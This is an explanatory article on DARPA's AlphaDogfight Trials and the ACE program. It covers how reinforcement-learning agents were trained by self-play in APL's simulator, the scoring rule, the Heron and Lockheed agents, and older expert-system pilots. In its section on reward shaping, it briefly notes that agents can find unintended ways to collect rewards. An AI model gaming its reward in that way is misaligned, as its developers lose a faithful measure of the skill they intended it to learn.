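# Self-play and air combat skill in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and Air Combat Evolution program

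## Dogfighting, learning by trial and error, and the judgment of when not to shoot

In August 2020, a computer program that had learned to fly by trial and error beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated gun fights. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition among eight teams of developers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for advanced research, describes the competition in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

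A larger DARPA program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), later put such software agents into a real jet and studied how far pilots trust them. Both efforts dealt mainly with the skill of getting into position against an opponent and hitting him. A fighter pilot also has to know when not to shoot, and it is much less clear that a machine can learn that in the same way.

### Dogfights and how pilots learn them

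A dogfight, which the military calls within-visual-range combat, is close combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Pilots fight using basic fighter maneuvers, the standard one-against-one turns and positions that they learn first. Air Education and Training Command's *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009), a US Air Force manual for new fighter pilots, defines these maneuvers by their purpose: to reach a position from which the pilot can use a weapon, to keep the opponent from reaching one, or to defeat a weapon the opponent has already used.

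A practice fight can start with the student behind the opponent, in front of him, or on even terms. From an even start, the two aircraft often fly toward each other and pass at close range, which pilots call the merge, and then each turns to point its nose at the other. The Air Force teaches three axioms for all of these cases. The first is "lose sight, lose the fight." Above 400 miles an hour, a small jet flying straight at the pilot or straight away can vanish from view within seconds. The second is to maneuver in relation to the opponent, not the horizon. The third concerns the tradeoff between energy and nose position. A hard turn points the gun at the opponent sooner but uses up speed that the pilot will want for the next turn.

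American pilots start learning to dogfight only after they earn their wings in a 53-week course, according to Columbus Air Force Base's *IFF*. They then enter Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals, which Bean (2019), in *IFF*, puts at eight weeks. The Navy's textbook, Naval Air Training Command's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016), covers offensive, then defensive, then head-on fights. Its chapter on safety and training rules, the limits meant to prevent deaths in practice fights, comes before all three. Students read the relevant part before a flight and review it afterward.

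Each training flight comes between a briefing and a debrief, and the Air Force manual treats it as a well-accepted axiom that most of the learning happens in the debrief. The instructor and student reconstruct the fight, identify the few errors that decided it, and work out what happened in each case, why, and how to prevent it. The instructor has to determine whether the student misread the situation, chose the wrong maneuver, or chose well and flew it badly. They do this even when the fight went well, because a good result sometimes comes from luck or an opponent's mistake. A win-loss score therefore leaves out the reasons for a result, which a human instructor also grades.

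Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed both programs, estimated in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020) that a pilot takes nearly a decade to gain the experience to fly at the level of the agents' human opponent.

### Why DARPA began there

DARPA started with dogfighting even though it expected dogfights to be rare in future. There has been little close-range air combat since the Gulf War of the early 1990s, as BigDATAwire's *AI Enlisted for Air Combat Training* (2019) pointed out. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) explains that a dogfight is a good test case for automation because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. The measurable outcome matters most here, because learning by trial and error requires a way to measure results.

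The other reason was trust. Air forces teach new fighter pilots to dogfight partly because it shows how well they perform and whether others can rely on them. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who were on Lockheed Martin's team in the trials, note in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that pilots must master dogfighting maneuvers before they move on to harder missions such as suppressing air defenses. DARPA wanted its agents to progress in the same order.

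The trials were an inexpensive way to test whether the idea worked, and DARPA (2019) described them as related to ACE but not formally part of it. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by APL staff, lists the questions behind the trials: whether anyone could teach an algorithm this kind of combat, whether DARPA could attract companies outside the usual defense contractors, and whether a competition would speed up development. Javorsek stated another goal, to earn the respect of fighter pilots.

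When DARPA (2020) announced the developers for ACE, Tim Grayson, who directed the office in charge, said that the program's ultimate focus was a protocol for "teaching humans to trust autonomy". DARPA's *ACE* also describes a division of work in which a human may keep the higher-level functions, such as choosing targets and weapons, while the machine handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. The pilot then commands several aircraft and no longer has to fly each turn.

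| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | DARPA announces ACE, with the AlphaDogfight Trials as a preliminary |
| 30 September 2019 | The trials begin with a kickoff |
| 19–21 November 2019 | Trial 1: the teams' agents fly simulated F-15s against opponents that APL built |
| 28–30 January 2020 | Trial 2: the simulation switches to the F-16, and APL fields a stronger opponent |
| 18 May 2020 | An extra online round, in which the teams' agents fight one another |
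| 18–20 August 2020 | The final, online because of the pandemic; the winning agent meets a human pilot |
| November 2020 | DARPA names five developers of agents for ACE |
| 2023–2024 | ACE agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot |

The trial dates come from DeMay and colleagues and from DARPA's April 2020 notice. DARPA's announcement of the result puts the first trial in October 2019, which looks like a mistake. Slides by Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, show a planned gradual move from the simulator to small commercial drones, then the L-39 jet trainer, and then the F-16. The flights against a human-piloted F-16 took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

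### Learning from a score

The winning agent learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. Pope and colleagues write a policy as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*. In the simplest version of the method, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

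In noughts and crosses, for example, the agent sees the board and picks an empty square. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. At first it picks at random, and it learns almost nothing from a single game, but over thousands of games it shifts toward moves that tended to come before wins and away from those that tended to come before losses. Nobody has to tell it that the center square is valuable, or that an opponent cannot block two open lines at once.

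The agent still needs an opponent. In self-play it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as fast as the agent does and the practice stays hard. This works well in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a single score trains both players. APL's simulated dogfights also ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more often than any pilot. DeMay and colleagues report that APL trained its most advanced opponents by self-play "without human input".

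What an agent learns through self-play depends on how it is scored. A father playing noughts and crosses with his five-year-old may see a winning move and choose not to make it. Under the scoring above, the agent never has a reason to do this, because passing up a winning move counts only as a missed win.

An untrained agent may fly for a very long time without once getting its gun onto the opponent, and if it never receives a reward, it has nothing to learn from. Developers often address this with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for steps such as getting closer to the opponent or pointing the nose nearer to it. They usually base these rewards on expert knowledge. DeMay and colleagues warn that agents can find unintended ways to collect the extra rewards, and that they may miss a better solution because the developer has fixed part of it in advance. Pope and colleagues accepted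 these drawbacks and built expert knowledge into their rewards.

### What pilots know and cannot easily say

Elicited expertise is knowledge that developers draw out of practitioners by interview, observation or review and write into a system. They can do this through reward shaping or, more directly, by writing a rule. One of the simpler opponents that APL wrote for the trials could apply a rule that an instructor could state in one sentence, slowing down sharply when an aircraft closed from behind so that the attacker overshot.

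Much of what a good pilot knows is harder to put into words. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report funded by the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that learners pass through five stages from novice to mastery, relying less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they advance. If so, a master pilot asked for his rules may well give the ones he learned as a beginner, which he no longer flies by. Dreyfus and Dreyfus based their model on careful description of how people acquire skills, not on experiments, so the five stages are better treated as a useful picture than as a measured fact.

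The Air Force manual describes visual cues that teach students to judge distance by eye. Another T-38 more than 6,000 feet away looks like a "cigar" with a tail, at 4,000 feet the canopy stands out from the fuselage, and closer in the student can read the letters on the tail. These are good cues, but they cover only the range to a friendly aircraft in formation, one of the easier judgments in the manual. For the other judgments, students need to see the situation for themselves. A student in ridder.aero's *The Last Step* says he flies head-on fights against an instructor because the instructor can show him the "sight pictures" he needs.

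Researchers have tried to get around this by asking pilots indirect questions. In *Knowledge Acquisition in Distributed Mission Training*, pilots rated how closely related each pair of 21 air-combat concepts was, before and after training, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of the most experienced pilots. This method can show that experts organize the subject differently from novices, but it doesn't produce instructions that a programmer could code.

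Self-play appeals to developers because it seems to make all this unnecessary. If the score is right and the simulator is fast, the agent can learn the skill on its own, including the parts no pilot could explain.

### Restraint

Restraint judgment is deciding whether force may or should be used at all, including the decision to hold fire or break off. It applies when a pilot has a good shot and must still decide whether to take it. Holding fire because the shot is poor is different. A pilot who waits until the range closes is saving ammunition, and an agent scored on hits will learn to do the same.

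- **An unidentified aircraft.** It does not answer the radio and it is flying toward something that the pilot has orders to protect. It could be a bomber, or an airliner with a broken radio. The pilot may be able to shoot it down with ease, and the ease has no bearing on whether he should.
- **An opponent who breaks off.** He turns for home in the middle of the fight. He may be beaten, short of fuel, or leading his pursuer into a trap. If the purpose of the patrol was to turn him back, the pilot has already achieved it. If he is likely to return in an hour with others, the case for pursuit is stronger.
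- **Crew parachuting from a stricken aircraft.** They are easy targets, and the enemy would lose trained people who are hard to replace. The laws of war nonetheless forbid attacking them while they descend.

In all three, the facts that matter are largely who is in the other aircraft, what he intends, and what the pilot's own side is trying to achieve, rather than the geometry of the fight. The Air Force manual comes closest to this subject in its passage on flight discipline, which it calls "perhaps the most important element for success" in aerial combat and describes as self-control, maturity and judgment. That passage is one short paragraph, much of it about teamwork, while the chapter on air-to-air maneuver runs to about sixty pages. The comparison is a little unfair because the manual is for a basic course, but it suggests that maneuvering is much easier to write a syllabus for than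 judgment.

Restraint is also easier to put into words than dogfighting skill, but harder to score. Lawyers and commanders have written a good deal of it into the laws of war and into rules of engagement, the orders on when pilots may use force. But the score in a simulated gun fight that ends when one aircraft is destroyed does not include restraint.

ACE's division of labor partly avoided the problem because a human could still choose the targets. Even inside the program, people had not settled how long that arrangement would last. On a slide about the lessons of the 2020 match, Javorsek listed as "debatable" where the human sits on the loop, meaning how closely a person supervises the machine.

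If an agent can learn to dogfight well without anyone asking fighter pilots how they do it, perhaps it can learn when not to shoot in the same way. The contrary claim is that it cannot, because no score defines restraint. The premise also needs checking, since at least one of the leading teams put pilots' knowledge into its agent.

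## How the scoring rule and self-play produced skilled agents

Agents become good at what earns them points, so how they fought in the AlphaDogfight Trials depended heavily on APL's simulator and its built-in scoring rule.

### The simulator

APL's arena, the Coliseum, combines JSBSim with APL's own software for running and displaying fights. JSBSim is an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves under the forces acting on it. Its F-16 has six degrees of freedom, so it can move along three axes and rotate about three. An open-source package already let a learning program fly a single JSBSim aircraft, and Pope and colleagues explain that APL extended it so that two F-16s could fight. The teams had to supply only their agents.

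An agent receives a list of numbers 50 times per simulated second and responds each time with four commands, for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. A pilot controls the first two with the stick and the rudder with pedals. The list gives the agent's own position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, fuel, thrust and remaining health, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. These values are exact because the simulator adds no sensor noise, and the opponent never drops out of view. This advantage matters when judging the match against the human pilot.

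Very small errors can change who wins. Pope and colleagues found that Lockheed Martin's agent, started from the same position, sometimes won on one model of graphics processor and lost on another. The outputs differed by about a millionth, which the team suspected was due to rounding. With fifty such differences a second, the aircraft soon ended up in a different position. The team retrained the agent with its inputs cut to six decimal places and its commands cut to two.

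### The damage rule

Neither aircraft fires anything. Each has a weapons engagement zone, a narrow cone ahead of its nose, and the simulator takes health from the opponent for as long as the opponent is inside it. If *d* is the distance between the two aircraft in feet, the damage per second is

(3000 − *d*) / 2500, for *d* between 500 and 3,000,

and zero at any other distance. At 1,000 feet this comes to 2,000/2,500, or 0.8 per second. At 2,500 feet it comes to 500/2,500, or 0.2, so one second at the shorter distance does as much harm as four at the longer one.

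An aircraft loses if its health reaches zero or if it drops below 1,000 feet. Pilots call this altitude the hard deck, and it stands in for the ground. If neither aircraft has lost after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

Accounts of the trials give different widths for the cone. Pope and colleagues give it an aperture of 2°. Benjamin Bell, who led development of the winning agent at Heron Systems, a small company, spoke of a 1-degree cone in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Both figures can be right if the aperture is the full angle from edge to edge and Bell's figure is the angle from the center line to the edge. Lockheed's reward for a good shot supports this reading, because it switches on when the nose points within 1° of the opponent's center. The team's penalty for sitting in the opponent's line of fire starts at 2°, which fits less neatly, though a team might reasonably want its agent to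 keep clear of the cone by some margin.

| Distance (ft) | Damage per second | Width of the cone (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 35 |
| 1,750 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 87 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 105 |

The widths assume the cone extends 1° on either side of the center line. At 1,000 feet, the cone is about as wide as an F-16's wingspan. As an agent gets closer, it does more damage but has more trouble keeping the opponent inside the cone. An aircraft pointed in a random direction would be on target about once in 13,000 tries, so an untrained agent almost never scores.

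The formula doesn't include ammunition or the direction the opponent is facing. A shot from behind, the position student pilots learn to fight for, earns no more than a head-on shot. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at 625 feet per second each, about 425 miles an hour, and both keep their noses exactly on target. The gap closes at 1,250 feet per second, so it shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 in two seconds. The damage rate rises from 0 to 1 in that time and averages 0.5, so each aircraft takes 1.0 of damage. If a fresh aircraft has a health of 1, a single perfect pass destroys it. Since the distance is always the same for both, an aircraft can come out ahead only by being on target for more of those two seconds.

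Under this rule, agents also make no separate decision to fire, and can hold their fire only by pointing the nose elsewhere. Bell said the cone spared developers from having to train an agent when to pull the trigger, a decision for which training examples are very rare.

### APL's self-play loop

Agents need easier opponents to practice on before they can usefully fight one another, so APL built four of increasing skill. DeMay and colleagues describe the simplest, Zombie, as a stand-in for a cruise missile, since it flies straight and level at a fixed speed. Rosie makes small changes of altitude and speed at set times. Bud FSM recognizes the state of the fight and picks a scripted response, and APL treated it as a novice pilot. AlphaMav0, the most skilled, was the only one of the four to learn by self-play, and APL treated it as an expert pilot. APL shared its opponents with the teams before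 the first trial and kept improving them.

The training method came from an APL research project that began in 2018, before the trials. It is a loop:

1. The newest agent fights stored earlier versions of itself and learns from the results.
2. At intervals, the Coliseum calculates how often the agent wins these fights.
3. Once the agent wins often enough, the Coliseum stores a frozen copy, which can still fight but no longer learns. The agent in training gets a new version number and carries on.
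4. The Coliseum estimates the skill of every version with an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players.
5. It draws the next opponent at random from the store, with better odds for the more skilled versions, and the loop starts again.

In an Elo system, each result is a noisy measurement of skill. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75% against that opponent, and a higher score raises the player's rating. A single result is weak evidence, so the Coliseum needs many fights between two versions to estimate the difference in their skill.

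The odds in the last step matter because an agent that fights only one opponent tends to learn that opponent's habits. For example, it may learn that the current version always breaks left after the merge, rely on that, and then lose to anything that breaks right. DeMay and colleagues wanted varied opponents close to the agent's own level, since an agent learns little from fights it always wins.

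They combined the loop with curriculum learning, in which the agent masters an easier task first, then moves toward the real one in stages. The Coliseum made the task one stage harder whenever the agent reached the target win rate. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (slides by Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company that reached the semifinals. The agent starts directly behind its opponent, then in other favorable positions, then on even terms, then at a disadvantage, and finally directly in front of the opponent.

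DeMay and colleagues argue that a good enough curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. Their claim that AlphaMav0 learned without human input refers only to the flying, since people still wrote the scoring rule, chose the stages of the curriculum and decided what win rate was high enough.

### Why self-play suits a zero-sum game

If u(A, B) is agent A's average result against agent B, then u(B, A) = −u(A, B) in a zero-sum game, so self-play needs only one score. When the game is also symmetric, meaning both sides have the same aircraft and the same chances at the start, an agent averages exactly 0 against a copy of itself.

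A deeper reason is that practice against copies can prepare an agent for opponents it has never met, as long as that practice removes every weakness they could exploit. Every finite game of this kind has at least one strategy, possibly a random mixture of several, that no opponent can beat on average. A player who uses it can expect at worst to break even, whoever the opponent is, though this guarantee is specific to zero-sum games. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never makes a mistake will not lose to anyone.

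Wins, losses and draws in APL's simulator are zero-sum. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator's built-in reward is not quite zero-sum, because it counts the damage an agent deals but not the damage it takes. An agent trained on that reward alone would have an incentive to avoid hits only because a destroyed aircraft can't score. Lockheed's team added its own penalty for being hit.

### How agents can chase each other in circles

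Self-play is not guaranteed to find the unbeatable strategy, even in a zero-sum game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes transitive games from nontransitive ones. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A always beats C, so all the players can be ranked in a single order, and an agent that beats its last version has improved. In a nontransitive game, such as rock-paper-scissors, this rule fails for at least some players.

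If an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its latest version, and it starts out playing rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but the agent ends up where it began. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes this as self-play improving against one opponent while getting worse against another, with no gain in overall strength.

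Which dogfighting agent is better seems to depend partly on the opponent. Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, is a set of separately trained policies with a selector that switches between them. Its developers kept many versions and tested two late ones for 100 fights each against a cautious opponent and an aggressive one. The version they sent to the final had 36 more wins than losses against the cautious opponent and 49 more against the aggressive one. For a later version, the margins were 43 and 36. A team choosing between the two should therefore consider which kind of opponent it expects to meet. Two test opponents are too few to prove that there are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the results do not look like a single ranking from weakest to strongest either.

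A weakness of rating agents by Elo is that an agent can have an excellent rating and still lose reliably to one opponent. For example, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively will end up with the same rating, even though each loses every game to one of the others.

The usual solution is to keep training against old opponents. In fictitious self-play, the agent faces all its past versions, so a new strategy also has to work against older ones. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) used this method for simulated dogfights. Each generation trained against all the earlier ones until its average reward had stopped rising for more than 50 rounds of training, and then the next generation began.

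Much of the training against all past versions is wasted because many of them are too weak or too strong for the agent to learn from (*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Prioritized fictitious self-play therefore picks the opponents that the agent has most trouble with. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a study of a simple fighting game, gives one such rule. The agent plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against stored versions. If it wins a share *p* of its games against a stored version, that version gets a weight of √(1 − *p*).

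If the agent beats three stored versions 96%, 75% and 36% of the time, their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they get about 13%, 33% and 53% of the games set aside for old versions. The agent plays the hardest version four times as often as the easiest, but it still plays the easiest, so it has to remember how to beat it.

Training against earlier versions of an agent does not always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that played only their current selves did better than agents that played stored versions. They won 43.5% of games against the hardest test opponent, compared with 40.6%, and the same pattern held with a second learning method. The gap is small, and none of the three fixed test opponents was built to find the agents' weak spots. Such a test can measure general strength but would probably miss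 the kind of weakness that training against old opponents is meant to fix.

There is some direct evidence that self-play beats training without it in air combat. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) tested agents trained by self-play against one trained without it, in 1,000 fights from random positions. The best self-play agents won about 750 and lost about 100. One that had mostly faced less sophisticated versions of itself won 574 and lost 309, so the quality of the opposition made a large difference.

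### From Go to StarCraft

Machines have learned games by playing them since at least the 1960s. Hussain and colleagues' timeline includes a machine that Donald Michie made from 304 matchboxes and some beads, which learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning in 1963. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon well enough to rival the best human players.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, was first trained on games between strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than the original. This result made it reasonable to hope that an agent could learn to dogfight without learning from pilots. Go suits self-play well because both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and a computer can play an enormous number of games.

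StarCraft II, a strategy video game, is harder because players cannot see most of what their opponent is doing and its strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) dealt with this by using a league, a pool of varied agents in which some were trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not learn entirely from scratch.

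### Heron's league

Heron Systems, which had about 30 employees, called its agent Falco. Brett Darcey, its vice president, told Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* that the company trained Falco in a competitive league "pretty similar" to AlphaStar's. Bell told Aviation Week that the league had 102 agents and that training took about five weeks in total. The agents differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. According to The Decoder, another agent then had to fight each of them repeatedly, so that it could not specialize in a single type of opponent.

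Heron's league held agents with different objectives, so it could include styles of fighting that might never have appeared in the training loop behind AlphaMav0. In that loop, APL stored earlier versions of one agent, which are likely to share its tendencies and weaknesses.

A week before the first trial, Heron's agents were not very good at flying at all, according to Bell. In the earlier trials, they hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, and Heron made eliminating this a priority for the final.

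Heron at first trained its agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which Lockheed also used. At each step, SAC tries to maximize *r* + α*H*, where *r* is the reward, *H* measures how varied the agent's choices are in that situation, and α sets how much that variety counts. The variety term keeps the agent exploring, and because SAC can learn from old fights as well as new ones, it needs fewer of them. Heron's agents stopped improving under SAC, and around February or March 2020 the company moved to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO learns only from fights flown by the current policy, so it needs more of them, but it limits how far each update can change the policy, which makes training steadier. Heron could supply the extra fights, and Darcey credited the switch with getting past the plateau. Lockheed stayed with SAC and came second, so SAC could also produce a strong agent.

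Falco chose new commands about ten times a second, while Bell thought many of its competitors did so fifty times a second. Heron wanted smooth flying above all, and Bell believed this smoothness won fights in which the two aircraft pointed at each other and both did damage. Whenever the nose of Lockheed's aircraft drifted out of line for a fraction of a second, only Falco kept scoring.

Falco became known for its head-on attack, which Darcey insisted nobody had programmed. Heron used a simple reward based mainly on the angle between Falco's nose and the target and on the distance to the target. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at basic fighter maneuvers that they could rarely get behind one another, and more and more of their fights ended in draws. Some agents broke the deadlock by shooting as they approached head-on, and Heron kept these agents because they won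 more often.

Darcey offered this explanation as the company's interpretation rather than a tested result, but it fits the damage rule well. The rule scores a head-on shot the same as one from behind, and the head-on shot comes first. The explanation also fits Darcey's account that when opponents refused the head-on pass, Falco fought a more conventional turning fight and won by getting behind them. This suggests that Falco had retained the maneuvers it learned earlier.

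It is harder to say how much the league itself contributed. Bell credited it with making Falco robust against any opponent, and he also credited Falco's smooth control. *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* (Host) gives a different reason from Darcey, that Heron had used reinforcement learning for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while rivals relied on expert systems or mixed approaches. All three explanations could be true. None of these accounts reports retraining Falco without the league to see how much worse it gets.

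### Lockheed's choice of opponents

Lockheed's team trained its agent, PHANG-MAN, against a pool of 30 opponents in addition to using self-play. Pope and colleagues report that training began with only easy, scripted opponents. Once the agent won more often than it lost, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and the separate policies inside it. Some opponents favored attack and some favored defense, and the team wrote others to imitate how rival teams' agents seemed to behave.

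Once the agent had fought every opponent 100 times, and if it was still winning overall, the software began choosing opponents according to recent results. Pope and colleagues write that the odds of choosing an opponent were proportional to the win/loss ratio over the last 100 fights with that opponent. They presumably mean the opponent's ratio, since they add that the agent fought hard opponents more often and opponents it consistently beat less often. The software updated the odds after every fight.

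It also kept the odds of meeting any one opponent between 0.2% and 11.7%. Equal odds across the 31 opponents, which included the agent itself, would be about 3.2% each. Over 10,000 fights, the agent would meet the easiest opponent at least about 20 times and the hardest no more than about 1,170 times. The lower limit guards against forgetting, and the upper limit keeps the agent from spending all its time on one difficult opponent and learning to beat only that one.

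This scheme is closer to the square-root rule from *FootsiesGym* than to APL's rule, because it selects opponents by the agent's results against each one rather than by their general ratings. If PHANG-MAN has trouble with one unusual agent that all the others beat, Lockheed's software will give it more practice against that agent, while selection by overall skill might not.

Training was still slow. Lockheed's low-level policies took up to a month to reach their best performance, and the selector took up to another week. A rented machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips could run only 21 copies of the simulator at a time. The bottleneck was JSBSim's calculation of airflow and forces, not the neural networks.

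### How much Falco had flown

Published figures for Falco's training are inconsistent. *AI Versus Ace* reported 4 billion dogfights, equal to roughly 12 years of experience. Aviation Week reported at least 4 billion training examples, billions of dogfights, and the equivalent of 30 years' experience in the F-16.

Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron's "four billion steps" were units of time, which he thought were a hundred milliseconds each. That matches Bell's figure of about ten commands a second. At that length, four billion steps add up to 12.7 years, which is evidently where the 12 years came from. The 4 billion cannot be fights, because even at ten seconds each they would add up to more than 1,200 years.

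Darcey said the agent that Heron submitted had 31 years of flight time. He did not explain the difference from 12.7 years. Perhaps the 4 billion steps covered only part of the training, which would fit Aviation Week's wording of "at least". The 31-year figure is the better one to use because the company itself gave it for the finished agent. No fight lasts longer than 300 seconds, so 31 years implies at least 3 million fights. The total could reach the billions only if the average fight lasted less than a second.

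Falco's 31 years of experience were continuous simulated flight, about 270,000 hours, all of it dogfighting. A human pilot with 30 years of service has spent most of that time on the ground. The F-16 instructor Falco beat, call sign Banger, had a little over 2,000 hours in the aircraft. By this measure, Falco learned very slowly but had an enormous amount of practice. If Heron fitted all 31 years into its five weeks of training, its computers simulated flight more than 300 times faster than real time.

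### What researchers use now

Research on reinforcement learning for air combat has grown quickly since the trials. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted papers with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in their titles and found 13 from 2020, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

The teams of 2020 would recognize the algorithms. Of the 22 studies in the survey's main table, 11 use PPO or a variant, and four use SAC. Many also split the work as Lockheed did, with one policy choosing the tactic and others carrying it out. For fights between groups of aircraft, researchers often give the learning algorithm information about the whole battle during training, but afterward let each aircraft act only on what it can see. QMIX, a common method of this type, learns how much each aircraft's choice adds to the team's result, and is structured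 so that the best choice for each aircraft is also the best for the team.

Self-play is common but not universal. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade one another, calls it the dominant approach for generating stronger opponents in tasks from air combat to drone sports. The survey's table mentions it for only eight of the 22 studies. Some of the others don't need it because they deal with navigation or missile evasion, where no opponent learns. *AgilePE* also warns about the known problem of agents cycling through the same strategies, and recommends the same remedies of storing opponents to train against and practicing more against the difficult ones.

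Most of this research still uses simplified simulations. Half of the studies in the table include no radar, and Pierron and Lahire note that many have identical aircraft fight on equal terms and assume that teammates can always communicate. JSBSim remains popular but slow. *BVR Sim* (2026) is one response, an open simulator designed to run large numbers of fights beyond visual range.

The scoring rules vary more than the algorithms do. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the cone is 8° across and reaches 3.5 kilometers, about four times as far as in APL's simulator. An aircraft inside it has an 80% chance of being destroyed at every step, and at 100 steps a second, that means it is destroyed almost immediately. An agent there needs to turn its nose toward its opponent first, but has little reason to develop Falco's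 steady aim because it never has to hold a target for long.

In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the agent decides when to fire, a decision that APL's cone removed. At each step, while flying an F-16 in JSBSim, it chooses whether to launch a missile, fire its gun, use countermeasures or do nothing. It can therefore learn to wait, but its objective is still to destroy the opponent before being destroyed, so waiting helps only if it leads to a better shot.

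Other researchers have moved away from learning everything from scratch. Pierron and Lahire describe a 2025 system for fights beyond visual range in which hand-written rules generate the possible maneuvers and a neural network selects among them. The agent has less freedom than AlphaGo Zero to discover moves nobody thought of, but a person has already reviewed its options.

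## How much pilots' knowledge went into the agents

Long before the trials, developers built simulated pilots almost entirely with knowledge they gathered from experts. One such simulated pilot, TacAir-Soar, has been under development since 1992. Its developers had to supply nearly all of its knowledge about fighting, so it is a useful baseline for judging how much the agents of 2020 learned by themselves.

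### Rules from interviews

*Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993) describes an early agent built from pilots' knowledge. The team wanted the agent to fly the other aircraft in simulators that train Navy pilots, because trainees soon recognized the existing automated opponents and exploited their weaknesses. The team interviewed former pilots and radar intercept officers, who operate a fighter's radar, and wrote what they learned into Soar, a general program for modeling how people think.

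The first mission was to intercept something like a cargo plane, which flies straight and level and never shoots. Even this takes three stages. The fighter fires a long-range missile, then a medium-range one, then turns in behind the target to fire a short-range one. It has to assume that each missile will miss, so it has to get into position for the next shot. This means it can't fly straight at the target, but has to stay some distance to the side of the target's path to leave room for the last turn.

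Jones and colleagues encoded the instruction to be a certain distance to the side at a certain point, along with the reason for that distance. With only the fixed instruction, an agent would do well only as long as everything went to plan. If it missed its chance for the medium-range shot, it might have no rule for what to do next. With the reason encoded too, the agent could get back on course for the short-range shot. The same reason applied to other kinds of intercept. If the aircraft got a better radar, the team needed to update only the agent's knowledge of radar.

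Asking pilots why a tactic works is one way to address the worry that experts recite rules they no longer use, but it was still a lot of work. The agent needed 13 to 17 "problem spaces", each holding the knowledge for one kind of goal, to deal with a target that did not defend itself. In 1993 the team had not finished the knowledge for fighting an aircraft that maneuvers and shoots back. The system later grew much larger. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* describes it as able to fly most of the missions the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft.

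TacAir-Soar's developers also had to study pilots because they wanted an agent that fought as a person would, including human weaknesses such as limited attention and slower thinking during a hard turn. The teams in the trials did not have this reason to rely on pilots, because their agents only had to win.

### From scripts to self-play

The eight teams in the trials included the defense contractor Lockheed Martin and SoarTech, the company that set out to bring TacAir-Soar into military use. According to Pope and colleagues, the proposed methods ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything. That description doesn't show where most of the teams fell in this range, but enough is known about two of them, and about APL's own opponents, to rank those by how much knowledge people supplied.

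| Agent | What people supplied | What the agent worked out |
|---|---|---|
| TacAir-Soar (1990s) | Tactics, and the reasons behind them, from interviews | Which known tactic suits the moment |
| Bud FSM (APL) | The stages of a fight and a response to each | Nothing beyond its script |
| PHANG-MAN (Lockheed) | Positions worth having, three styles of fighting, practice situations and opponents | How to fly each style and when to switch |
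| Falco (Heron) | A simple reward, the order of training, and reviews of its flights | How to fly and which tactics to use |
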